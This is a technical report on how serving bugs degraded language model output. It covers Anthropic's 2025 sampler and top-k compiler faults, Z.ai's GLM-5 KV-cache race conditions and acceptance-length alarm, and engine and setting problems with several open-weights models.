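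The bf16 format keeps seven binary digits after the leading one, and a tutorial from PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, demonstrates that an eighth is lost. Between 16 and 32, this leaves steps of 0.125. As an invented example, suppose the highest score is 17.30, which bf16 stores as 17.25. One operation finds the maximum in fp32 and gets 17.30. Another keeps only the tokens whose stored bf16 scores are at least equal to that maximum. It discards the best token because 17.25 is less than 17.30. Every other token fails the same comparison, because rounding can make two scores equal but never reverses their order. The list of candidates is then empty, and what the program returns depends on how its next step handles an empty list.

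Rounding can also make two operations pick different top tokens. If a second token scores 17.28, bf16 stores that as 17.25 too. An fp32 operation ranks the first token higher, while a bf16 operation finds a tie and may pick the second. This is closer to Anthropic's description, in which operations at different precisions did not agree on the most probable token, which sometimes dropped out altogether.

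Engineers at Anthropic first noticed the missing token in December 2024, in requests at temperature 0, where the most likely token is the only correct choice and its absence is easy to spot. They added a workaround for this case. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the precision setting and concluded that the compiler had been working as intended. They rewrote the sampling code to handle the mismatch and treat tokens near the top-p threshold more carefully. They also removed the workaround, since the cause seemed to be gone. The postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August as the deployment date.

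The workaround had been hiding a fault in a different operation, approximate top-k, which Anthropic used to find the most probable tokens quickly. Finding them exactly requires comparing a very large number of scores, and TPUs are much slower at comparisons than at multiplying matrices. In *TPU-KNN*, Chern, Hechtman and colleagues (2022) put the top speed of one generation of TPU at 274 trillion operations a second for matrix multiplication and only 4.3 trillion for other work such as comparisons. They concluded that an exact, general-purpose search could not run efficiently on such chips, and devised an approximate one for finding similar items in a database.

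Their method divides the scores into bins, keeps only the highest score in each bin and then sorts the survivors. It makes a mistake whenever two of the best k scores fall into the same bin, because only the higher one survives. More bins make this less likely. To find at least a share r of the top k on average, the method needs roughly

L = (k − 1) / (1 − r)

bins. The version in JAX, Google's library for writing such programs, aims by default for r = 0.95. For the top 50 tokens that means about 49 / 0.05 = 980 bins, and an average loss of no more than two or three of the 50. Accuracy costs time, however, since every extra bin adds a survivor to the final sort, and *Faster Approximate Top-K (2025)* identifies that sort as the bottleneck in most settings.

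In the kettle example, suppose there are only two bins, with "stove" and "hob" in one and "table" and the Thai character in the other. The method returns "stove" and "table" and loses "hob". With 980 bins, "hob" would share a bin with "stove" only about once in 980 times. The method always returns "stove", because the highest score overall is also the highest in its bin. A correct approximate top-k can therefore lose the second-best token, but it rarely does, and most of the tokens it loses are further down the list, where the sampler would seldom have drawn them.

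This guarantee failed on Anthropic's TPUs. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. The same code gave correct results on an ordinary processor, so the fault was in XLA's translation of the program for the TPU (a miscompilation), not in the method. Since batch sizes vary with traffic, the same prompt could work on one attempt and fail on the next.

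Anthropic does not describe the error inside the compiler, but *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026), written by engineers on Google's XLA team, describes a very similar one. It affected a top-k search when the compiler was handling a small batch. To sort a list of 1,024 scores quickly, XLA assigns them in turn to 128 parallel lanes, numbered from 0. The score at position 259 ends up in lane 3, behind two others. After sorting, the program has to recover the original position of each top score, which in this case is 2 × 128 + 3 = 259. The faulty code computed 2 + 3 × 8 = 26, so it attached the right score to the wrong position. In a language model's sampler, the same error would replace the chosen token with an unrelated one.

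Anthropic confirmed the top-k bug only in Haiku 3.5, where engineers rolled back the change on 4 September. They rolled it back for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug. They could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 despite extensive attempts, but removed the new code as a precaution. The other two bugs also affected Sonnet 4 during those days, so they alone could explain complaints about it.

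While investigating, the engineers found that exact top-k was no longer as slow as it had been. They switched to it and moved more operations to fp32, accepting a small loss of efficiency. They also warned that the corrected code might include slightly different tokens near the top-p threshold, so a few customers might want to adjust their settings. Exact top-k removes the approximation but can still be miscompiled, since the mistake with the 128 lanes that Cano and colleagues describe occurred in an exact sort.

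Anthropic's postmortem reports wrong tokens, broken code and poorer answers across the three bugs, but no endless repetition or replies in which Claude seemed to despair of itself. A wrong token can in principle start a loop, but the postmortem does not show that serving bugs cause loops or apparent breakdowns.

### Why diagnosis took weeks

A month passed between the first misrouted request and the first correction. Anthropic had received complaints since early August but could not distinguish them from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only in late August, as they became more frequent and persistent. Users were also unhappy for other reasons. In a statement that InfoQ reproduces, Todd Underwood, the company's head of reliability, apologised for a "rough summer" and mentioned capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August.

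Anthropic normally checks a new version with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and releases it to a small group first. These checks did not detect the decline, perhaps because misrouting a small share of requests barely changes a benchmark score. If a model answers 80% of a 500-question benchmark correctly and 0.8% of its requests go to the wrong server, the score would drop by only 0.64 points even if every misrouted answer were wrong. Chance alone typically moves such a score by about 1.8 points. An evaluation sent directly to a correctly configured server would not detect a routing fault, however many questions it had.

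Claude's recovery from isolated mistakes hid the output corruption in a similar way. Many benchmarks grade only the final answer. If a Thai greeting appears halfway through a solution and the model still reaches the right number, the benchmark records a success, whereas a human reader would notice the error at once. Huang and colleagues also found, in experiments with flipped bits, that models were more vulnerable while processing the prompt and choosing the first token than later on. A benchmark is therefore especially likely to miss an isolated error late in a long reply.

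A release to a small group can miss a fault that depends on batch size, because test servers that receive less traffic than the rest may never form the batches that trigger it. Anthropic does not say whether this happened.

Privacy rules made the complaints harder to investigate. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. People who complained on social media that Claude had become stupid didn't provide the prompt, the reply or the name of the server, so engineers had nothing to reproduce.

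The overlap between the bugs made them harder to diagnose. At the end of August, a poor answer from Sonnet 4 could have come from a long-context server, a misconfigured TPU or possibly the new sampling code, and fixing only one of these would not have stopped the complaints. Reports jumped on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody connected the two at first because the change was routine.

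Anthropic identified the causes gradually. On 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), an entry in its incident log, listed two separate faults. One had affected Sonnet 4 since 5 August, and the other had affected Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 since 26 August. Anthropic was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. On 12 September it added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault, and within ten minutes it announced that it had found the root causes. The postmortem, published on 17 September, described three bugs.

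The top-k bug was also hard to debug because its behaviour changed with the operations that ran before and after it, and with whether debugging tools were switched on. Programmers call errors that vanish under observation "Heisenbugs", and Cano and colleagues explain how they arise on TPUs. XLA fuses many operations into one kernel, and the intermediate results never leave the chip's fastest storage. To inspect one of these results, an engineer has to add an instruction that writes it to ordinary memory. This splits the kernel, the compiler arranges the two halves differently, and the error often disappears.

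One of their cases involves the same kind of omitted rounding as the bug in Claude's sampler. A program was supposed to round each number to 16 bits and subtract the result from the original to measure the rounding error. XLA left out the rounding, so the program subtracted each number from itself and got zero 131,072 times. When engineers split the kernel to inspect it, the numbers passed through 16-bit memory, which rounded them, and the results were correct. The team eventually found the cause by pausing the chip partway through the unsplit kernel and reading its registers.

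Roune (2025), in *Testing and Benchmarking of AI Compilers*, calls an intermittent error in a program's results the worst kind of bug, because every test can miss it and it can then go unnoticed for a long time. Roune, who once led software development for a generation of TPUs, considers XLA the best-tested compiler in the field but thinks approximate top-k had not been tested enough because it was new. The operation was not very new, though, since Chern and colleagues had released it in the Google libraries JAX and TensorFlow by 2022, three years before the problems at Anthropic.

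Some outsiders thought simpler tests would have been enough. The programmer Mike Hearn, whom InfoQ also quotes, was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks of a single piece of code. He pointed out that Anthropic's program for reproducing the compiler bug only printed its results, and that the company's main response was to run more evaluations of whole models. The criticism has some force, because a list of numbers has a definite maximum even though a language model's reply has no single right wording. A test could compare the TPU's result with an ordinary processor's at every batch size in use.

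Even so, such tests might have missed the fault, because an operation that fails only alongside certain others can pass when it runs alone. Google's experience also suggests that testing has limits. According to Cano and colleagues, XLA has more than 40,000 unit test definitions, and a full pass involves well over a million runs. Despite this coverage, their newer methods, which include teams of AI agents that search the compiler for errors, have led to fixes for over 142 bugs, most of which gave wrong numbers without any error message. In another case, an automatic test flagged a fault, but nobody had fixed it when a customer's evaluation results fell by a factor of 100 a few days later.

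Anthropic promised evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve real users. The continuous checks should help more with routing faults, because their test questions would take the same path as users' questions. The company also planned better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. It asked users to keep reporting bad answers, since reports of specific changes had helped it separate the three faults. It needed such reports again in spring 2026, when users complained about Claude Code for weeks before the company admitted further engineering errors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*).

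## Garbled and repeating output from GLM-5 under heavy load

In spring 2026, users of GLM-5 reported garbled text, rare characters and endless repetition. Repetition was not on Anthropic's list of symptoms. GLM-5 is an open model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). Z.ai built it largely for coding agents, in which a model reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. The problems appeared during long, complicated tasks of this kind.

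One subscriber complained that GLM-5.1, the next version, sometimes became incoherent in long sessions, although other sessions of more than 200,000 tokens had gone well. The headline of a report on the problems by the technology site QbitAI used Chinese users' slang word for a model that seems to have become stupider. TraeAI's *GLM-5* summarises the report. Z.ai published its own explanation, *Scaling Pain of Coding Agent Serving*, on 30 April 2026, according to TraeAI's *Scaling Pain* (2026), an index entry for the Chinese version. Few English-speaking programmers seem to have noticed it. The post's most popular submission to the forum Hacker News got 12 points, compared with 618 for the launch of GLM-5.1.

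The company blamed two bugs in KV cache handling. The cache stores the keys and values that attention reads at every new token. Both bugs were race conditions, errors in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

### Reproducing the fault

Z.ai's service handles hundreds of millions of calls from coding agents every day. According to the news summary *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, engineers first tried and failed to reproduce the reported faults locally, which suggested to them that the model was not the main cause. This was weak evidence on its own because the fault was rare. If four requests in 10,000 go wrong, a test of 1,000 requests has about a two-in-three chance of showing no failures, and engineers would need about 7,500 requests for a 95% chance of seeing one.

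The engineers then simulated the conditions of the live service. They varied the ratio between two groups of machines, described below, and increased the load until between three and five requests in every 10,000 produced anomalies. Heavy traffic doesn't alter a model's weights, but it affects how quickly the serving software has to reassign memory and how long data waits in a queue. This result was therefore much better evidence of a serving bug, and the engineers looked for the fault in the memory reassignment and the queueing. The whole investigation took weeks.

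A coding task can involve 100 or more calls to the model. At four failures per 10,000 calls, a 100-call task has about a 4% chance of at least one failure. A failure partway through may do more harm than a bad answer in a chat, because the harness may send the garbled text back with the next call.

### A late write into reused memory

Large providers often run prefill (the pass over the whole prompt) and decode (generating the reply) on separate machines. Prefill mostly needs fast arithmetic, while decode mostly needs fast memory. On a shared machine, a long prompt can also delay other users' replies. Splitting them also lets engineers tune each stage independently. In vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026), a test of the later GLM-5.2 used prompts of 16,000 tokens and replies of 1,000. The prefill machines met their target with time to spare, but the decode machines took close to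 40 milliseconds per token, so the engineers concentrated on decode.

This arrangement requires a very large transfer between the machines, because after prefill the keys and values for the whole prompt have to reach the machine that will generate the reply. NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving software describes how this works with the inference engine SGLang. The decode machine reserves space in its chip's memory, and the prefill machine writes the cache straight into that space over the network. This technique, remote direct memory access (RDMA), is fast because the receiving machine's processor does not have to handle the data as it arrives. As a result, that processor doesn't inspect each write and cannot reject one that comes too late.

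The error at Z.ai arose when a request ended early. With two requests, A and B, the sequence would run roughly like this:

1. The decode machine reserves a slot in its memory for request A, and the prefill machine prepares to write A's keys and values there.
2. Request A ends before the transfer is complete, perhaps because the user cancelled it.
3. The decode machine marks the slot as free and gives it to request B.
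4. B's keys and values arrive in the slot, and the model begins to write B's reply.
5. The last part of A's transfer arrives and overwrites some of B's entries.

For the rest of B's reply, attention compares each new token with some keys from a different text. B's surviving entries might keep parts of the answer sensible. The entries from A could in principle carry information from another user's prompt, but the published accounts describe garbled text, not readable pieces of someone else's code.

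Most requests are unaffected because the transfer usually finishes before anyone cancels. Even when it doesn't, the freed slot may stay empty long enough for the late write to do no damage. Coding agents make a damaging write more likely because their long prompts produce large caches, which take longer to transfer. At the 128 kilobytes per token used in the example at the start of this report, a prompt of 80,000 tokens has a cache of about 10 gigabytes, which takes a fifth of a second to move over a link that carries 50 gigabytes a second. GLM-5 stores its cache differently, so its figure will differ, but any queue on the network lengthens the delay. Heavy load also shortens the time before the decode machine reuses a slot. A programmer who tries one prompt on an idle machine is therefore very unlikely to reproduce the problem.

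Z.ai fixed this by making the decode machine wait for confirmation before it reuses a slot. When a request ends early, the decode machine now notifies the prefill machine. The prefill machine confirms that the slot is safe to reuse only if it has not started writing or has finished all its writes. Some slots stay empty longer than necessary, which wastes a little memory, but a late write can no longer land in another request's cache.

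A contributor to SGLang had fixed a related race condition in February 2026. When a request finished, the engine could give its row in an internal table to a new request while a calculation still in progress was reading that row. The program then stopped with an "index out of bounds" error, which developers could trace. The contributor fixed this by holding back the row for one more step. Z.ai's engine raised no such error, because the overwritten memory still contained valid numbers.

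Some providers check for errors of this kind. Cloudflare runs GLM and Kimi on its own network, and its serving software compares records of the cache pages each request uses. If the records don't match, the software aborts the request. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* reports that this reduced throughput by 0.38% to 0.79% in a test with two prefill and two decode machines. The engineers ran the check separately from the attention kernel because building it into the kernel would have introduced a new race between groups of threads on the chip. The test went no higher than eight simultaneous requests, which is light traffic compared with Z.ai's. A check on which request owns a page might also miss Z.ai's fault, because B did own the slot and only its contents were wrong.

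### Reading a cache before it has loaded

The other error involved conversations that pause and resume. A coding agent resends its whole history at every step with a little new text at the end, so the engine has already computed nearly all the keys and values for the next prompt. When Z.ai tested a later improvement for this kind of work, it used a cache hit rate of 90%, so the engine had to compute only a tenth of the prompt. The chips do not have enough memory to keep the cached keys and values for every open conversation, so HiCache, a component of SGLang, moves older entries to larger, slower storage and copies them back when the conversation continues.

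To save time, the engine copies data while it computes. The chip runs two queues of operations, a load stream that brings back stored entries and a forward stream that performs the model's calculations. While the forward stream works on one layer, the load stream can fetch the entries for the next. The chip does not synchronize the queues automatically, so the code must include an instruction that makes the forward stream wait until the data it needs are complete. In Z.ai's version, the existing code did not guarantee this wait. If the copy took longer than expected, the forward stream read whatever was in memory at that moment.

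According to Z.ai, the wait was missing just before an operation it calls the Indexer. In ordinary attention, the model compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation in a conversation of 100,000 tokens. *GLM-5*, Z.ai's page for the model on the sharing site Hugging Face, describes a design called sparse attention, which avoids most of this work. The indexer first computes a quick score for every earlier token, and the full attention calculation then uses only the tokens with the top scores. (This is a top-k selection, like the one in a sampler, but it chooses which parts of the context to read instead of which word to write.) The indexer has its own cache, an eighth the size of the main one.

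Suppose the indexer must pick 2,000 of 100,000 earlier tokens. If part of its cache still holds numbers from another conversation, its scores for that part are meaningless, and the tokens it selects may have little to do with the current step. Even if every key and value in the main cache were correct, the model would then fail to attend to the function it was editing or the instruction it had just received. Without that context, it might well drift or repeat its own recent text. Z.ai has not published a trace of a damaged reply that would show this happening.

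After the change, the forward stream waits for the indexer's cache before it continues. Z.ai reported that this type of error disappeared and the system was stable under similar loads.

Both faults had appeared when prefill was falling behind, so the engineers also reduced the pressure on it. They used a scheme called LayerSplit, in which each chip stores the cache for only some of the model's layers and broadcasts it to the others as needed. LayerSplit raised GLM-5.1's throughput by between 10% and 132% on prompts of 40,000 to 120,000 tokens at the 90% cache hit rate. It runs the broadcast alongside the indexer's calculations to hide the delay. Like HiCache, it copies data while computing, so it needs the kind of synchronization that the HiCache code had lacked.

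### Acceptance length as an alarm

Finding a few bad replies among 10,000 requires an automatic check. Stray Thai characters are easy to detect in an English answer, but garbled text is harder to detect in a coding agent's output, which normally contains symbols, file paths and half-finished words. Z.ai found a signal in speculative decoding, where the software already counts how many of the small predictor's proposals the main model accepts.

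Engineers use two related measures. The acceptance rate is the share of proposed tokens that the main model accepts. The acceptance length is usually the average number of tokens gained per pass, including the one the main model supplies. AMD's *Forced acceptance length* reports a benchmark run with an artificially fixed acceptance length, in which the predictor proposed 1,400,000 tokens over 200,000 passes, or seven per pass. The software accepted 553,980 of them, so the acceptance rate was 0.396 and the acceptance length was 1 + 7 × 0.396, or 3.77 tokens per pass.

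The number of proposals per pass in Z.ai's service is not public. If it were three, and each proposal had the same chance a of acceptance once the ones before it had passed, the average length would be 1 + a + a² + a³. Three values of a give:

| Chance of accepting a proposal | Tokens per pass | Share of all proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.42 | 14% |
| 0.80 | 2.95 | 65% |
| 0.98 | 3.88 | 96% |

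Z.ai's monitor stops a reply if the acceptance length is below 1.4 after more than 128 tokens. In the table, this corresponds to a predictor that is wrong about seven times in ten. Z.ai associated such low values with garbled text and rare characters, and attributed them to a mismatch in the KV cache. The kettle example shows how such a mismatch could lower acceptance. If the predictor gives "stove" a probability of 0.7, the software always accepts it when a healthy main model gives it 0.705, but only 0.02/0.7, or about 3%, of the time when a damaged cache leads the main model to give it 0.02. The damage may affect the predictor too, but it and the main model are unlikely to go wrong in exactly the same way, and nonsense is hard to predict.

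Waiting for 128 tokens prevents false alarms. With three proposals per pass and an acceptance chance of 0.8, about one healthy reply in 200 would by chance average 1.4 tokens or fewer per pass over its first five passes. These false alarms would be more than ten times as common as the anomalies Z.ai was trying to find. By 128 tokens, a healthy reply has gone through about 43 passes, and such a low average would be extremely unlikely.

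The monitor also stops a reply if the acceptance rate rises above 0.96. Z.ai linked very high acceptance to repetition and attributed this to degraded attention patterns. A loop is easy to predict because each repetition pushes the probability of the next one closer to 1, as the experiments with repeated sentences showed, and a small predictor can copy the last sentence as well as a large model can. The threshold has to be this high because a model also accepts most proposals when it writes useful but predictable text, such as a copy of a long file with one changed line or a table with the same labels in every row.

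Very low acceptance points towards a fault in the calculation, because the main model's output differs from its own predictor's guesses. Very high acceptance means only that the text is predictable. That alarm can stop a loop but can't identify its cause, because a small reasoning model looping on a healthy server would also set it off.

Low acceptance also has causes other than bugs. In *EAGLE3 acceptance rate varies significantly across prompt distributions*, a Hugging Face discussion, people using a separately trained predictor found that acceptance depended heavily on the kind of prompt. One participant attributed this to a mismatch between the predictor's training data and real traffic, and got longer accepted runs with GLM-5.1 after further training on Chinese business data. The right threshold also depends on the model. LMSYS (2026), which develops SGLang, writes that GLM-5.2 often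 reaches an acceptance length of five or more, so a fall to 2 would be suspicious for that model, even though it would be acceptable under Z.ai's limit for GLM-5.

The monitor would probably miss a single wrong token followed by correct calculation, since the predictor's guesses would soon match the main model's output again. It would probably also miss a fluent wrong answer. The method suits damage that persists, such as an error in part of the cache. It also takes little compute, and engineers can watch the counts without reading anyone's conversation, which would have been useful to Anthropic in 2025.

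### How many replies went wrong

The published rates are hard to reconcile. The simulation produced three to five anomalies per 10,000 requests, or 0.03% to 0.05%. Yet *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"* states that repairing the late writes reduced the rate from over 0.001% (one request in 100,000) to below 0.0003% (three in a million). The rate in the simulation was thus 30 to 50 times the reported rate before the repair.

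There are two plausible explanations. The engineers deliberately raised the load in their simulation, so the fault may have been far more common there than in the live service. Alternatively, the percent signs may be a mistake. As plain fractions, 0.001 and 0.0003 mean ten and three requests per 10,000, which is much closer to the simulated rate. On 200 million calls a day, bad replies would have fallen from about 2,000 a day to 600 if the percentages are correct as printed, or from about 200,000 to 60,000 if the figures are plain fractions.

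On either reading, the fix removed about 70% of the anomalies. Some of the rest may have come from the HiCache fault, which needed a separate fix, and some may have been ordinary loops that GLM-5 would produce on any server.

The garbling and repetition disappeared in Z.ai's local tests and returned under load, and its engineers found two faults that could disturb attention. GLM-5 is therefore the best documented example so far of a serving problem that looked like an agent failing mid-task. But the rates combine all the symptoms. Without separate counts of garbled and looping replies before and after each repair, nobody outside the company can tell how many of the loops came from the cache.

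### How a serving fault can enter the weights

In the cases so far, the weights were fixed while the serving software changed. During reinforcement learning, the serving software can also affect the weights. In this stage of training, which Z.ai used for GLM-5, a model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. An inference engine generates the attempts, often the same engine that later serves customers, because training also needs fast generation.

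Two programs therefore compute probabilities for the same text. The inference engine computes them as it writes, and the training software computes them again to work out how to change the weights. The method assumes that the two sets of probabilities agree, or at least that the training software can correct for any difference by comparing them at each token. Suppose the engine gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the training software gives it 0.2. The correction then treats the token as one that the current model would write only a third as often as the engine did, even though both programs use the same weights. Small differences compound over a long attempt. If the two probabilities differ by 1% at every token, always in the same direction, the probabilities of the whole text differ by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens.

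Sparse attention can cause such disagreements. Suppose two earlier tokens tie for the last place in the indexer's selection, and one of them is the word "not". A fast top-k routine may break the tie differently between runs, so the engine might include "not" when it generates the answer, while the training software leaves it out when it recomputes the probabilities. Training would then adjust the weights as though the model had generated its answer without attending to that word. A top-k routine that always breaks ties the same way removes this source of error but is usually slower.

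Occasional garbling is probably less dangerous than a mismatch that affects every attempt, which can push the weights in the wrong direction at each update. If a late write ruins four attempts in 10,000, those attempts fail, and training slightly discourages both the nonsense and the sensible tokens that came before it. The 9,996 unaffected attempts would normally outweigh this.

Z.ai's account of the spring describes serving faults that could not be reproduced locally, which suggests that GLM-5's weights were sound. If an engine fault had altered the weights during training, the model would misbehave on every server, and a suspect server's output would match that of a reference implementation.

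## The same open weights run on different servers

Anyone can download an open-weights model and run it with another engine or setting to see whether a fault persists, which outsiders could not do with GPT-4, Grok or Claude. If the fault disappears, the weights alone did not cause it. A fault that appears on every server comes from something the servers share, which is usually the weights but can also be a settings file or chat template that came with them.

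| Model | Symptom | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Endless exclamation marks or one repeated word | KV cache from fp8 to the default format | Normal text |
| Gemma 3 | Fluent wrong answers | vLLM replaced by Transformers | Right answers |
| QwQ-32B | Loops and broken code | Order of the samplers in llama.cpp | Working code |
| Kimi K2 | Missing and invalid tool calls | Prompt formatting for vLLM | 1,007 valid calls instead of 218 |
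| DeepSeek V3.1 | A stray Chinese character | The weights themselves | Fewer stray characters, according to DeepSeek |

### A cache in eight bits

GLM-4.7-Flash is a smaller relative of GLM-5, with about 30 billion weights. Unsloth, a company that repackages open models for people to run themselves, offers a version with the weights rounded to 8 bits. On the Hugging Face page for that version, *GLM-4.7-Flash-FP8-Dynamic*, a user reported that vLLM printed rows of exclamation marks or repeated one word indefinitely. The user was running the model on four Nvidia H200 chips with the KV cache set to fp8. In reply to questions from Unsloth, the user said that the problem began immediately and that the output returned to normal with the default cache format.

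A nearly identical report appears on the page for Z.ai's original model, in discussion 48, *Endless Repetition?*, which evilperson068 had opened about a different problem. The command and symptoms match, but the weights were in bf16 rather than rounded to 8 bits, so the rounding was not the cause.

Switching back to the default format doesn't show what was wrong with the fp8 cache, because the setting changes both the precision of the stored keys and values and how the attention kernel reads them. Both reports list numerical instability involving that kernel, FlashMLA, as a suspected cause, but neither includes a test of it. The cause could also be scaling. The usual fp8 format here can't hold numbers above 448, so engines can divide keys and values by a scaling factor before storing them. Choosing good factors requires measurements on real text, known as calibration. Unsloth replied that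 it had been planning to calibrate the cache as well, but didn't know whether that would cause problems.

People often attribute rows of exclamation marks to invalid numbers. When a calculation overflows, it can produce NaN ("not a number"), a marker for an undefined result. Any sum that includes NaN is also NaN, so one bad entry in the cache can spread through attention to every logit. A simple search for the highest logit starts with token 0 and replaces it only if it finds a higher score. Every comparison with NaN is false, so the search returns token 0. Some routines rank NaN above all other numbers, but they return the first NaN they find, which is also at token 0. In many vocabularies, token 0 is "!" because the list begins with the printable ASCII characters in order, starting after the space.

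This mechanism would work, but neither discussion mentions NaN or token 0, and nobody in either one printed the logits. It also can't explain the replies that repeated a word, since a word has a different token number. Keys and values that were badly rounded but still valid could have caused those replies. The token numbers and logits from a single bad reply would show which happened.

The original complaint in discussion 48 probably had another cause. evilperson068 was using Ollama, a program based on llama.cpp for running models at home, and got the same block of text over and over even in bf16. Unsloth's *GLM-4.7-Flash*, a guide to running the model, reports that llama.cpp fixed a bug on 21 January 2026 that had caused looping and poor output. In most layers of GLM-4.7-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model, a small router scores many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through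 only a few. Before the fix, llama.cpp converted the router's scores with softmax instead of the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which converts each expert's score separately.

Suppose the two chosen experts have scores of 2 and 1. The sigmoid function gives 0.88 and 0.73, so the experts contribute 55% and 45% if the software rescales these to add up to 1. With softmax they contribute 73% and 27%. Software that uses the wrong function still chooses the right experts, but it mixes their results in the wrong proportions in layer after layer. Some models also add a correction to each expert's converted score before choosing, and in those models the wrong function can also lead the software to choose the wrong experts.

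The wrong setting was also in the files that people had downloaded, so Unsloth asked them to download the model again. In the discussion *DISABLE REPEAT PENALTY or set = 1.0*, a user who had downloaded it again noticed that the second of the two files for the 16-bit version had not changed. This would be expected if the correction changed a setting in the first file and not the weights. Before the correction, people on separate computers would have seen the same loops and could reasonably have blamed the weights.

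### The $100 sandwich order

Gemma 3's drop of nearly 30% on the common-sense test HellaSwag was much harder to notice because its text on vLLM stayed fluent. An example from Gu and colleagues shows how plausible the errors looked. A customer orders two subs at $7.50 each, two bags of chips at $1.50 each and two cookies at $1 each, with a 20% delivery fee and a $5 tip. On Hugging Face's Transformers library, Gemma 3 calculated item totals of $15, $3 and $2, added them to get $20, and reached $29 with the fee and tip.

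On vLLM, the first three lines were the same. The model then calculated the cost of the food as 15 + 15 + 15 = 45 and the fee as $9, but gave a total of $100. Even with its own wrong figures, the total should have been $59. The answer is well laid out and sounds confident, so a reader would find the error only by checking the arithmetic, and would then probably conclude that Gemma 3 was bad at arithmetic.

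Most of Gemma 3's layers attend only to a window of recent tokens, 1,024 in all but the smallest version. Every sixth layer attends to the whole text. vLLM applied the window to all the layers, so the model had only indirect access to text outside the window. The sandwich question is much shorter than the window, so the full prompt presumably contained other text, such as the worked examples that often precede the question in these tests.

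SGLang, the other engine in the study, also had a bug in Gemma 3's sliding window. It set the window size incorrectly, and the model produced garbage. The two engines' mistakes with the same feature thus caused very different symptoms. Someone who had tried Gemma 3 only on those two engines, with both bugs present, might have blamed the weights. The correct answers from Transformers rule out the weights as the cause.

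Changing the number of chips can reveal a fault even when the engine stays the same. Gu and colleagues list a case in which Qwen3.5-4B produced garbled output on SGLang when two chips shared the work of each layer, because one part of the program passed the wrong arguments to another. When the chips divided the model by layers instead, a different fault made the answers wrong. The weights on disk were intact, but the second chip had never loaded those for the final step, which turns the model's calculations into logits.

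### How sampler settings made QwQ loop

People who ran Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B at home in March 2025 complained that it never stopped thinking. In the Hugging Face discussion *QwQ-32B-Q5_K_M Cyclically thinking*, Unsloth first told a user to check the settings, then reproduced the loop, including with the official files, and later announced a fix. Daniel and Michael Han (2025), in *Run QwQ-32B effectively + Bug Fixes*, traced the problem to the way llama.cpp combined its samplers with repetition penalties. Unsloth's copies of the model worked in vLLM and Transformers, which suggested that the weights were sound.

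Unsloth's guide *QwQ-32B* gives commands for two runs of a test prompt that asks for a version of the game Flappy Bird in Python. The runs use the same model file, random seed and penalties, and differ only in the order of the samplers. By default, llama.cpp applied DRY, a penalty on repeated sequences, before it removed unlikely tokens, and applied the temperature last. Unsloth moved truncation and temperature ahead of DRY, and the resulting game ran. The default order produced some looping and a program that used a variable before defining it. When Unsloth kept the default order and raised the ordinary repetition penalty from 1.1 to 1.5, the code broke into fragments such as "current_scor e".

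The Hans had ruled out several other causes. The 16-bit version failed in the same way as the 4-bit one, so coarse rounding of the weights did not explain the failure. Changing the long-context handling or a small constant in the normalisation step made no difference. llama.cpp and Transformers also used the same token IDs.

A repetition penalty can do more damage when applied before truncation than after it. The usual penalty divides the positive logit of any recently used token by the penalty value. Suppose a program needs a closing bracket, which has a logit of 20 and has already appeared many times. The only serious alternative is a wrong token that has a logit of 15 and hasn't appeared yet.

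| Repetition penalty | Bracket's logit | Bracket's probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0.993 |
| 1.1 | 18.2 | 0.96 |
| 1.5 | 13.3 | 0.16 |

Applying a penalty of 1.5 before top-p sampling makes the wrong token the most likely. If top-p sampling at 0.95 comes first, it keeps only the bracket, so no penalty can change the choice. The order of these steps explains the broken syntax better than it explains the loops, which the Hans do not account for. A penalty might prolong a reply by suppressing the words the model normally uses to end its reasoning.

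The new sampler order may not have been what helped. The Hans' list of samplers omits the ordinary repetition penalty, which switches the penalty off in versions of llama.cpp that treat it as one of the samplers in the list. The Hans found that switching it off also worked, so the fix may have been mainly the removal of the penalty. The published comparison also uses a single prompt and seed.

The recommended order didn't stop the loops for everyone. In *Eval bug*, a report to llama.cpp's developers, zhaoyukoon described repeated output from QwQ-32B with that order and nearly all the same settings. But zhaoyukoon's command also selected a chat template made for a DeepSeek model, which could have caused the repetition by itself. QwQ-32B's weights also give it some tendency to loop, since Pipis and colleagues saw loops in 4% of its responses. The settings probably made those loops more common.

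### Tool calls from a dozen hosts

Users of Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, complained about faulty tool calls, and the company suspected that other hosts were running the model badly. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* checks many commercial hosts by sending each one 4,000 requests and comparing the replies with those from Moonshot's own API.

The first measure is whether the host calls a tool on the same occasions as the official API. Precision P is the share of the host's calls that the official API also made, and recall R is the share of the official calls that the host also made. The score combines them:

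F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Because sampling is random, the official API doesn't agree perfectly with itself. For the September 2025 version of Kimi K2 it averaged 84% over repeated runs and never fell below 82.71%, so Moonshot accepts any host above 80%. The second measure is the share of tool calls whose contents fit the required format. These are some of the results from 15 November 2025:

| Host or engine | F1 | Tool calls | Share in valid format |
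|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | Reference | 1,274 | 100% |
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 1,453 | 100% |
| Chutes | At least 80% | 1,271 | 96.7% |
| vLLM | At least 80% | 1,325 | 76.0% |
| Together | At least 80% | 1,266 | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 1,042 | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 644 | 84.5% |

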